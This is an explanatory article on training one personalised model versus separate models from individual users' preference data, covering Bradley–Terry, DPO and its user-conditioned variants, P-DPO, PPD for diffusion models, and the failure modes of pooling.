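# One personalised model for many users, or a separate model for each: learning from individual preference data

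## Preference data and the three ways to train on many users

Preference data records people's choices between the outputs of an AI model. A person sees two answers to the same prompt, or two images, and picks the one they prefer. Developers then train the model to produce outputs like the ones people pick. This has become the standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. It works smoothly when people pick the same output, but they often pick different ones.

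*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs of answers with four judges for each pair. A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is a better gift. One answer goes through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, and the other essentially says, in 53 words, that it depends on the person. The judges disagreed about which was better. If Ines prefers the long answer and Tom the short one, what should a model learn from them?

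Mistakes do not seem to explain disagreement in general, although standard training treats it as error that enough data will average out. Zhang and colleagues found disagreement in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset, after leaving out cases where nobody felt strongly. In the samples they checked by hand, length played a part in 38% of the disagreements from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, and errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. The taxonomy of disagreement in *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot. A single pair does not show which of these lay behind Tom's choice, so one needs several choices that are recorded as his.

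There is also more than one possible goal for a model whose users disagree. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish personalisation, which means giving a particular individual an answer that suits them, from covering the range of views in a population or matching how common each view is. A model could do well at one of these and badly at another. The problem with Ines and Tom is about personalisation, specifically whether each can get the answer they would choose and whether Ines's choices help the model serve Tom.

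### From a comparison to a trained model

A comparison, also called a preference pair, is one judgement by one user that, for a given prompt $x$, the output $y_w$ is better than the output $y_l$ (w for the winner, l for the loser). To learn from comparisons one needs some assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams from match results. Each output has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between the two rewards:

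$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An output whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every output for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. The model extends to choices among more than two outputs, and *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) gives that general version with a separate reward function for each user.

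A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. It is often a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it until it gives a high probability to the choices people made. The model that generates the outputs is the policy, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it produces $y$ in response to $x$. In classical reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit the reward model first and then train the policy to earn a high reward, less a penalty:

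$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the policy before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the policy could move towards outputs for which the reward model's scores are very inaccurate, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

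Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The penalised problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible output, so nobody can compute it in practice. Turn the equation round, though, and the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO). It is easiest to read with a short name, $\rho_\theta$, for the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model:

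$$\rho_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with trainable weights $\theta$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model with fixed weights, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set. The symbols $x$, $y_w$, $y_l$, $\sigma$ and $\beta$ have the same meanings as above. DPO needs no separate reward model because it uses $\beta$ times the log-ratio of policy to reference model probabilities as the reward.

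At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the implied chance that $y_w$ is preferred is 50% for every comparison. Training then raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with larger steps on the pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the training data holds only Tom's choice, and the policy has so far doubled the probability of the short necklace answer and halved that of the long one. The log-ratios then differ by 1.39. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.14, which raises the implied chance of Tom's choice to 53%.

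DPO is the most prominent of a family of methods that, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, solve the RLHF objective without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It remains in use. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which documents a family of open models, describes a DPO stage for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The developers kept the prompts of an existing dataset, discarded its answers and preference labels, and had a judge model score new answers. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became $y_w$ and the lowest-scoring became $y_l$. This produced 245,898 pairs, none of which records a particular person's preference.

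Image models can learn from comparisons too. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise over many steps. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a method called D3PO that spreads each preference across those steps. One drawback the survey mentions is that fine-tuning directly on comparisons requires having them on hand, whereas a fitted reward model can score outputs for new prompts and be reused in later rounds.

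### One dataset, three options

The DPO loss has no place for the person who made the comparison. To train on many users without losing track of their differences, each record needs a fourth entry:

$$\mathcal{D} = \{(x_i,\; y_{w,i},\; y_{l,i},\; u_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}$$

The new entry $u_i$ identifies the user and can contain very little information. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) requires only a scorer ID, which shows which comparisons came from the same person. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also allows text alongside the ID, such as demographic details or a person's description of their own preferences. Public data with such an entry is scarce. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the PRISM dataset, for which 1,500 people from 75 countries filled in a survey, wrote their own prompts and rated the answers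 of 21 language models.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines three ways to fit a reward model to this kind of data, and the same division applies to policies.

A pooled model ignores $u$, so users share every weight. Li and colleagues point out that this assumes every user has the same chance of preferring one output to another. That may be roughly true for factual accuracy or safety, but it is false for length. They prove that when several users have judged the same pair, a freely fitted reward model reproduces the share of users who preferred each output. If seven users in ten share Ines's preference for the long answer, the pooled model gives each of the ten a 70% chance of preferring it. If all ten are certain of their taste, the estimate is off by 30 percentage points for the seven and by 70 for the three, and the error for the minority increases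 as the majority grows.

The resulting policy will hardly ever give Tom the short answer, even though 30% of users prefer it, unless the reference model favoured it very heavily. A 70% share for the long answer corresponds to a reward lead of $\log(7/3)$, about 0.85. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exact solution above multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the long answer rather than the short one by about 4,800. Those odds stay the same only if users are evenly split.

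Many training pipelines go further and take a majority vote on each pair first, which removes the three dissenters from the data. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with treating each person's label as a separate training example, which preserves the seven-to-three split and is, strictly speaking, what a pooled model does. Kirk and colleagues also point out that a pooled model can suit individuals to some extent by accident. People ask about different things, so a model that learns which responses people prefer for each sort of prompt partly learns what suits the people who ask it. This doesn't help Ines and Tom, who asked the same question.

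With separate models, the developer sorts the comparisons by user and fits one model to Ines's and another to Tom's. Both start from the same model but share nothing learned in training. Other users' preferences can't override Tom's in his own model, but it also learns nothing from them. If Tom has judged twenty answers about gifts, his model can't use what a thousand other users revealed about good answers on tax or cookery. Dong and colleagues regard the approach as optimal in theory, provided each user supplies enough data.

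Keeping a full copy of a large model for every user would be wasteful, so the separate part is often an adapter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a kind of adapter that leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ of the base model fixed and adds to it a trainable product $BA$ of two thin matrices. The inner dimension they share, called the rank, is far smaller than the dimensions of $W_0$. Many adapters can then share one copy of the base model, and switching from Ines to Tom means replacing Ines's small $BA$ with Tom's.

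A user-conditioned model trains on everyone's comparisons and also takes as input $u$, a representation of the individual user that identifies who is asking. The reward becomes $r(x,y,u)$ and the policy $\pi(y \mid x,u)$, so one set of shared weights can rank the long answer first for Ines and the short one first for Tom. In the simplest version that Dong and colleagues consider, $u$ is the user's ID, placed in front of the prompt. Li and colleagues learn a vector for each user jointly with the policy, using a form of the DPO loss that includes the user. The diffusion survey describes a similar method for images, which derives the representation from a few of the user's own comparisons and feeds it into the image model.

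The line between shared and individual can fall almost anywhere. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, treat it as a question of allocation, of how much capacity to adapt users can hold in common and how much each must have alone. Statisticians have an older vocabulary for the same choice: complete pooling, no pooling and partial pooling. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models to individual raters, gives a classical formula for partial pooling. Take some number $\theta_j$ that describes user $j$, for instance how much the user values brevity. The formula blends an estimate from that user's data with an estimate from everybody's:

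$$\hat\theta_j = \omega_j\,\hat\theta_j^{\mathrm{local}} + (1-\omega_j)\,\hat\theta_{\mathrm{pool}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance between users, and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of the estimate from user $j$'s data alone. With only a few comparisons from Tom, $V_j$ is large, $\omega_j$ is close to zero, and the formula treats Tom much like the average user. As he makes more comparisons, $\omega_j$ approaches one. When the two variances are equal, the estimate is halfway between the average and the user's own estimate. A user-conditioned neural network usually has no explicit $\omega_j$, so it has to learn a similar balance in training, and that balance isn't guaranteed to be a good one.

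### Seen and unseen users

A user is "seen" if their comparisons were in the shared training data and "unseen" otherwise. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tests models on both. To test a model on Ines as a seen user, researchers hold back some of her comparisons, on prompts that are new to the model, and check whether it can predict them. To test it on her as an unseen user, they leave all of her comparisons out of the shared training data.

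All three options can be evaluated with the first test, but they differ on the second, which involves a new user. A pooled model treats the new user like everyone else. With separate models, the new user has no model until someone collects enough comparisons to fit one. A user-conditioned model can reuse its shared weights but may lack a representation of the new user, since a vector learned for one user ID is no use for another. Kirk and colleagues' model keeps a generic vector for this case, trained to capture what users have in common.

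"Unseen" users differ widely in how much information the model has about them. It may have nothing, a written profile, or some comparisons the user made after the shared training ended. Dong and colleagues try 30, 100 and 300 comparisons per new user. Sui and colleagues test on users who supplied none of the shared training data. Their model can use a test user's history, which consists of past inputs and outputs rather than comparisons, but never the output it has to predict. An accuracy figure for unseen users is hard to interpret without knowing which of these situations it describes. Overlap between training and test data can also inflate a result. Wu and Bodhwani recommend holding out whole questions, groups or combinations of attributes, and checking whether the training and test data share a source.

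Reward models are easier to score than policies. The user has already chosen between two outputs, so researchers can check whether the model ranks them the same way. A policy generates new outputs that the user has never judged, and Bose and colleagues point out that a fixed dataset gives no way to ask the user about them. Researchers must either find the user again or use another model as the judge. Such judges are typically trained on pooled comparisons and tend to favour the majority's preferences.

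## Fitting one model to many users' comparisons

### What pooled training learns

People waver, so take a softer version of the necklace example. Seventy per cent of users are like Ines and choose the long answer, $y_1$, nine times out of ten. The other 30% are like Tom and choose it one time in ten. If nobody records who made which comparison, the data contain a single rate, the share of all comparisons that $y_1$ wins:

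$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

Write $m$ for the scaled margin $\beta[\rho_\theta(x,y_1) - \rho_\theta(x,y_2)]$, the quantity inside the logistic function in the DPO loss. The slope of the average loss on this pair is $\sigma(m) - 0.66$, so a policy that is free to fit the pair reproduces the observed rate exactly, with $m = \ln(0.66/0.34) \approx 0.66$. The margin and the rate are both 0.66 only by coincidence. If the policy also receives the user as an input, it can fit each group's rate, with a margin of $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ for Ines and $-2.20$ for Tom.

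Here too, the pooled policy with $\beta = 0.1$ gives everybody the long answer nearly every time, unless the reference model strongly favoured the short one. Users like Ines would choose the long answer 90% of the time and users like Tom 10%, which averages to 66% across all users. A policy that takes the user as an input gives Ines the long answer and Tom the short one, and each would choose the answer they get 90% of the time. Ines is no better off, so the rise in the average from 66% to 90% comes entirely from users like Tom.

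Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, put the general case as a game. A player picks $y_1$ or $y_2$, a random user turns up, and the player scores a point if that user prefers the chosen answer. Let $z(u)$ be the probability that user $u$ prefers $y_1$. A player who must choose before the user appears can do no better than back the overall favourite. A player who sees the user first can back that user's favourite, and does at least as well on average:

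$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\max(z(u),\,1-z(u))\big] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}_u[z(u)],\;1-\mathbb{E}_u[z(u)]\big)$$

In the necklace example, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.66. When $y_1$ is the overall favourite, the difference between the two sides is $\mathbb{E}_u[\max(0,\,1-2z(u))]$, so only users who lean towards $y_2$ contribute to it. Here 30% of users contribute 0.8 each, giving 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Barreto and colleagues also consider a question where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. If everyone is certain of their preference, the gain from knowing the user is 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.5.

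*From Correctness to Preference* (2026), which concerns AI agents that choose between two courses of action, proves the same inequality and adds that the gain typically grows with disagreement. That is right for disagreement about which option is better, but not for disagreement about how much better it is. If half the users pick the long answer 95% of the time and the other half pick it 55% of the time, their preferences differ a great deal, but knowing the user brings no gain because both groups pick the long answer more often than not.

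The player in the game knows $z(u)$ exactly, but a model has to estimate it. Barreto and colleagues point out that when all users agree, a user-aware model can't fit the data better than a pooled one and may need more examples to fit it as well.

With more than two possible answers, pooled training also has to put them in order, and the order can be a strange one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgement but is not an input to the model. Who the person is counts as hidden context in pooled data. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a freely fitted reward model ranks outputs by their Borda count:

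$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \text{average over alternatives } y' \text{ of } P(y \succ y' \mid x)$$

Here $P$ is the chance that a randomly chosen user prefers $y$ to $y'$. A well-known weakness of Borda count, a common voting rule, is that it gives little weight to how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, while a minority badly need to know about it. A chatbot trained on their anonymous comparisons learns to leave the grant out.

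The ranking does match average utility if hidden context only adds random noise that is independent and identically distributed across outputs. Tastes like Ines's and Tom's don't meet that condition, because whatever makes a user value the long answer more also makes them value the short one less. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

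*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to DPO and gives an example about summaries. A third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the same values with long and short swapped. The last third value the medium one at 1 and the others at 0. The average value is 1.33 for long and for short, and 1 for medium. Yet the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons against either of the others, so pooled DPO ranks it first. A summary that a user values 1 higher than another wins 73% of that user's comparisons, and one valued 3 higher wins only 95%, so the two groups that mildly prefer medium outweigh the one that strongly prefers the alternative.

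The order can also depend on which responses the developers sampled, and more data doesn't fix this. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two types of user disagree about three responses, and raising the third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

For a single user who follows Bradley–Terry, the Borda order and the reward order are the same, so a model that can tell users apart avoids the problem. Even limited information about who made each comparison helps. Shirali and colleagues derive a first-order correction to pooled DPO that needs only pairs of comparisons known to come from the same person, without identifying that person.

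### Adding the user to DPO

The derivation of DPO carries over to many users with very little change. Dang, Singh and colleagues, in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, start by writing the penalised reward problem separately for each user. User $u$ has a reward function $r(x,y,u)$, and the best policy for that user has the same form as before:

$$\pi^*_u(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x,u)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y,u)/\beta\big)$$

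At this stage there are as many policies as users. Dang and colleagues then suppose that one network has enough capacity to represent them all, so that $\pi_\theta(y \mid x,u)$ can equal $\pi^*_u(y \mid x)$ for every $u$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x,u)$. The normalising factor now depends on the user as well as the prompt. It still cancels, because the same person judged both outputs. With the log-ratio redefined to include the user, the loss looks almost the same as before:

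$$\rho_\theta(x,y,u) = \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x,u) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{user}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_w,u) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l,u)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The reference model doesn't receive the user. Everyone starts from the same place and pays the same price for moving away from it.

The derivation assumes that the network has enough capacity to set its behaviour for each user independently. The loss is a sum of ordinary DPO losses, one per user, each weighted by how many comparisons that user supplied, so such a network would minimise the sum by minimising every term separately. The result would be exactly the set of separate models, and the network would learn nothing about Tom from Ines's comparisons. The assumption therefore removes the reason for training one model. Real networks can't treat users independently,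 which lets them transfer what they learn from one user to another but also forces them to compromise between users.

Another problem with unlimited capacity is that the model would treat a single choice as a certainty. The necklace calculation used each group's true rate, but in most datasets Tom judges a given pair only once, so his observed rate for the winner is 100% and the margin that minimises the loss is infinite. Limited capacity and a limited number of training steps prevent this.

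The derivation also assumes that $u$ distinguishes the users. If Ines and Tom have the same representation, even a larger network can at best fit the average of the people who share it, which in the necklace example is again 0.66.

### P-DPO: learned vectors in front of the prompt

Li and colleagues implemented this for text with a method called P-DPO. A language model turns each token of a prompt (a word or part of one) into a vector. P-DPO puts a few extra vectors in front of these to represent the user, a technique known as soft prompting. The extra vectors don't correspond to any words, and training adjusts them directly, along with the language model's weights.

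In the simplest version each user's vectors are the sum of a shared part and a personal offset. For larger groups Li and colleagues build them from a shared bank instead:

$$e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,V_k$$

Each bank entry $V_k$ is a full set of user vectors, and only the $K$ weights $w_{u,k}$ are specific to user $u$. Kirk and colleagues use ten vectors per user with Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 components each. Learning separate vectors for 1,500 users would take about 61 million numbers, whereas a bank with $K = 10$ takes about 410,000, plus ten weights per user. The bank also lets users benefit from each other's comparisons. If Tom's weights resemble those of a hundred other people, their comparisons shape the bank entries that his vectors depend on.

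P-DPO uses every comparison twice, once with the real user and once with a generic user, $u_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{P-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\alpha\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_u) + (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_{u_0})\Big]$$

$$\Delta_u = \rho_\theta(x,y_w,u) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l,u)$$

The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between the two terms. The generic term is effectively pooled DPO, since every comparison in it has the same user input. If training fitted the necklace example perfectly, the generic vector would produce a margin of 0.66, while Ines's and Tom's own vectors would produce 2.20 and $-2.20$. A new user gets the generic vector and therefore the majority's answer, which is right for someone like Tom 10% of the time.

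Li and colleagues first tested whether one network can learn opposite policies. They took the ten most prolific annotators from a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts and replaced their judgements with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. They then trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, with $\alpha$ set to 0.5. The model wrote much longer summaries for the seven, but for the three it ended its output immediately without writing anything. With the generic vector, its summaries were about as long as those of a pooled model.

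They count the empty summaries as a success, which is fair as a test of the mathematics. If someone always prefers the shorter text, the Bradley–Terry reward for brevity has no upper limit, and the best possible output has zero length. No summary in the training data was empty, so the model had extrapolated. But a real person who always picks the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary. Comparisons show which direction someone prefers, but not where to stop, unless some of the pairs include an option that goes too far.

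In a second test, Li and colleagues used six simulated users with opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. GPT-4 judged the answers and preferred P-DPO's to a pooled model's 91% of the time on average. The figure was 100% for the user who wanted concise answers and 63% for the user with the opposite taste, whom the pooled model presumably already suited quite well. P-DPO even won 70% of the time against the base model given a prompt that stated the user's preference.

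The evidence from real people's preferences is weaker. On PRISM, different versions of P-DPO won 62% to 66% of comparisons with pooled DPO, as judged by GPT-4o simulating each user. Li and colleagues counted a tie as a win for both sides, so two equally good models would each score above 50% if there were any ties. The test used only 76 samples from 20 users, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. When Kirk and colleagues asked 530 of the PRISM participants themselves, P-DPO had only a marginal advantage over pooled training.

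### PPD: four comparisons and an image model

PPD, Dang and colleagues' method for images, computes a user's representation from four of that person's comparisons, so it can do the same for any new user who supplies four. It avoids learned user vectors because they would leave new users with only a generic default. FSPO takes a similar approach with text.

The representation comes from LLaVA-OneVision, an existing model that reads both images and text. It receives the four captions, each with the image the user preferred and the one they rejected. It is instructed to describe every image, explain how the two in each pair differ, and then summarise the user's taste in a short profile. PPD takes as input the model's internal state at the last token of the profile rather than the profile's text, since this vector can carry more information than the words do. To check that the vector contains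 information about the user, Dang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 300 users it came from. The right user was among the classifier's top 16 guesses 90% of the time, against about 5% by chance.

The image model is Stable Cascade. Like other diffusion models it consults the prompt through cross-attention, in which each part of the image being formed takes a weighted average of information from the prompt's tokens. PPD adds a second cross-attention layer beside each existing one and sums the two outputs:

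$$Z' = \mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) + \mathrm{Attention}(Q, K_u, V_u)$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image, the keys $K$ and values $V$ from the prompt, and $K_u$ and $V_u$ from the user vector. Training changes only the new layers, which have 150 million parameters. One pass through the data takes about two hours on eight H100 processors, according to the supplement to *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*.

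DPO needs the probability of each output, and diffusion models have no practical way to compute that for an image. PPD follows an earlier method, Diffusion-DPO, and substitutes the error in predicting noise. It adds random noise $\epsilon$ to an image, has the network predict that noise, and measures how much larger the error is than the reference model's:

$$\delta_\theta(y^t,x,u) = \big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y^t,x,u)\big\|^2 - \big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^t,x)\big\|^2$$

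$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPD}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\,T\,\omega_t\big[\delta_\theta(y_w^t,x,u) - \delta_\theta(y_l^t,x,u)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $y^t$ is the image at noise level $t$, $T$ is the number of levels, and $\omega_t$ is the weight for level $t$. The loss falls when the network, given this user's vector, gets better at denoising the image the user preferred and worse at denoising the other.

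During training, PPD sometimes replaces the user vector with zeros at random. Dang and colleagues say this regularises the model and also lets people run it without specifying a user. The zero vector resembles P-DPO's generic term but may have a different effect. If the code follows the printed formula exactly, a zero vector makes $V_u$ zero, so the new layers contribute nothing and the result would be plain Stable Cascade instead of a pooled model.

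Dang and colleagues first ran an experiment with three automatic scoring models as artificial users. One, based on CLIP, scored how well an image matches its prompt, another scored visual appeal, and the third, HPS, estimated human preference. The team relabelled the training pairs according to each scorer. They then trained one model with the scorer's identity as input (the conditioned model) and a separate model with the same architecture for each scorer. The last row of the table gives the conditioned model's gain over the base model as a share of the separate models' gain.

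| | CLIP | Visual appeal | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.97 | 5.33 | 23.87 |
| Pooled DPO, original human labels | 32.48 | 5.46 | 25.96 |
| One conditioned model | 32.66 | 5.92 | 27.51 |
| Three separate models | 32.96 | 6.42 | 28.61 |
| Share of the gain kept | 70% | 54% | 77% |

So the shared model keeps about two-thirds of the gain on average. Dang and colleagues call its win rates comparable to those of the separate models, which is generous given the scores for visual appeal. The pooled row isn't directly comparable with the others, because that model learned from the original human labels rather than the three scorers' labels.

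This experiment is close to a best case for separate models. A scoring model can label an unlimited number of pairs, so each separate model had plenty of data and little to gain from the other two. Pick-a-Pic, the dataset of human choices that PPD uses, has about 800,000 pairs from 5,000 people, an average of about 160 each. A separate model with 150 million trainable parameters might do far worse with so few comparisons, but the experiment doesn't measure how much worse.

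The conditioned model can also combine tastes. When Dang and colleagues gave it a mixture of the three identities, the scores changed with the proportions, although it had been trained only on unmixed identities. They say that separately optimised models can't do this. But Li and colleagues mention earlier work that merges separately trained language models to suit a chosen combination of preferences, so the two approaches differ less than Dang and colleagues suggest.

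For the test with real people, Dang and colleagues used 277 users from the training data and 192 new users. Each model made one image per user from an unfamiliar caption. They then gave GPT-4o (GPT-4o mini, according to the supplement) examples of each user's choices and had it judge which image that user would prefer. They showed it each pair in both orders and discarded pairs on which its answer changed. On real pairs from the dataset, this procedure matched the user's actual choice 83% of the time. PPD beat Stable Cascade in 83% of comparisons for users from the training data and 78% for new users (76% in the abstract).

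A small drop from seen to unseen users is encouraging, but these numbers don't measure the benefit of personalisation, because the comparison is with the base model, Stable Cascade, which had no training on Pick-a-Pic. Part of PPD's advantage must come from learning what most people like in a picture, which pooled training would also teach it. In the table above, pooled training on human labels raised all three scores. A win rate against a pooled model on the same real users would have been much more informative.

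### Conflicting gradients and ignored users

When training starts, the user input may have little effect on the output. If it has none, and Ines chooses the long answer while Tom chooses the short one, their comparisons push the shared weights in exactly opposite directions. Averaging leaves only the pooled update. Much of the training signal cancels out until the model learns to respond to the user input, and only then can it serve both users.

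Averaging can make the model worse for one user even when another step would improve it for everyone. Suppose a model has two weights, and the direction of steepest improvement is $(4,1)$ for Ines and $(-1,1)$ for Tom. The sum is $(3,2)$. A small step in that direction improves the model for Ines but makes it slightly worse for Tom, since $(3,2)\cdot(-1,1) = -1$. A small step along $(0,1)$ would have helped them both. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) describes this problem for DPO with several objectives rather than several users. It adapts an existing method, CAGrad, which searches for the step that most improves the worst-off objective. Plain CAGrad can overcorrect towards an objective that the developer cares less about, so the 2026 method caps the correction.

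*Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026) lists other remedies. PCGrad removes the part of one gradient that opposes another, and Nash-MTL treats the choice of update direction as a bargaining game. Both search for a point from which no small step helps every user, but many such points exist, and neither method determines which one suits a particular preference. It's also unclear how well gradient surgery would scale to thousands of users with a few dozen comparisons each, when every user's gradient is a noisy estimate. The paper's own approach includes grouping participants to limit interference between them.

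A different failure is that the model never learns to use the input that represents the user. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this in variational preference learning (VPL), a reward-modelling method. VPL has an encoder that turns a user's comparisons into a probability distribution over a hidden vector, and a reward model that takes that vector as input. With a toy dataset about pets, the encoder clearly separated users with different tastes. With more realistic data containing two or four types of user, it put them all in one cluster, and the reward model ignored the vector and became in effect a pooled model.

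Kim and Kim suggest two causes. First, comparisons are noisy and hard to compress, so the hidden vector is unreliable early in training and the reward model learns to predict choices without it. Second, a powerful reward model can explain most choices from the prompt and the answers alone. VPL's loss also penalises moving the vector's distribution away from a standard one, so when the vector doesn't improve predictions, leaving it uninformative gives a lower loss.

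To test for this, they swap the winner and loser in every one of a user's comparisons and feed the result to the encoder as if it came from a person with exactly opposite tastes. If the output doesn't change, the encoder has learned nothing about preferences. On the pets data, a version built on Llama 3.1 8B failed the test, while one built on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B passed. In the version that passed, swapping reversed the sign of the distribution's average and left its spread unchanged. Based on this observation, Kim and Kim added a term to the loss that rewards the encoder for mirroring its output in this way. In their experiments, it reduced the collapse and improved predictions.

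*VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, uses the same remedy and measures the problem more directly. It compares how well the model does with the right user's vector and with one shuffled in from another user. This check works for any user-conditioned model. A win rate over the base model can't replace it, because a model that ignored its users would be a pooled model and could still beat the base model comfortably. P-DPO behaved in opposite ways for the two groups of simulated annotators, which shows that it was using their vectors. For PPD's real users, the 78% doesn't show whether the model was using theirs.

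The choice of training pairs can also move a personalised model away from what its user wants. Many personal datasets contain only what each user wrote, with no rejected alternative, so developers have to make up the comparisons. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, ask which made-up pairs are worth training on, since a DPO step can conflict with the interests of the user it is meant to serve. Let $q(y)$ score how well an output $y$ suits that user. A DPO step on a pair is useful if it points in a direction that raises the expected score, which one can check by taking the inner product of the DPO gradient and the gradient of the expected score.

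Computing those gradients for every candidate pair in a large language model would cost too much, so Jin and colleagues simplify. They assume that the gradients for different outputs are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, and that the policy hasn't moved far from the one that generated the outputs. The expected improvement is then roughly proportional to

$$\sigma(-\hat z)\,\big[q(y_w) - q(y_l)\big]$$

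where $\hat z$ is the current scaled margin between the two outputs. The best pair has a large gap in quality and is one that the model doesn't already rank correctly with confidence. No gradients are left in the rule, despite the paper's title.

Jin and colleagues generated ten candidates per prompt with the 2023 model LLaMA2-7B, supplying it with relevant examples from the user's history. For $q$ they used ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the text the user wrote. On generating abstracts, a model trained only to imitate users' texts scored 0.367. Further training with DPO lowered the score to 0.249 when each pair set the user's text against a random output from the base model, but raised it to 0.448 when the pairs were chosen by the new rule. The best existing method scored 0.417.

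Most of the improvement seems to come from the gap in quality. Removing the factor $\sigma(-\hat z)$ left the score on abstracts at 0.448. The factor made much difference only on news headlines, where it raised the score from 0.251 to 0.264. Jin and colleagues used ROUGE to choose the pairs and to grade the results, so some of the gain may come from training towards the test metric. ROUGE also measures word overlap, which is a rough guide to whether a user would prefer the text.

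## Describing users by identifier, demographic attributes or written profile

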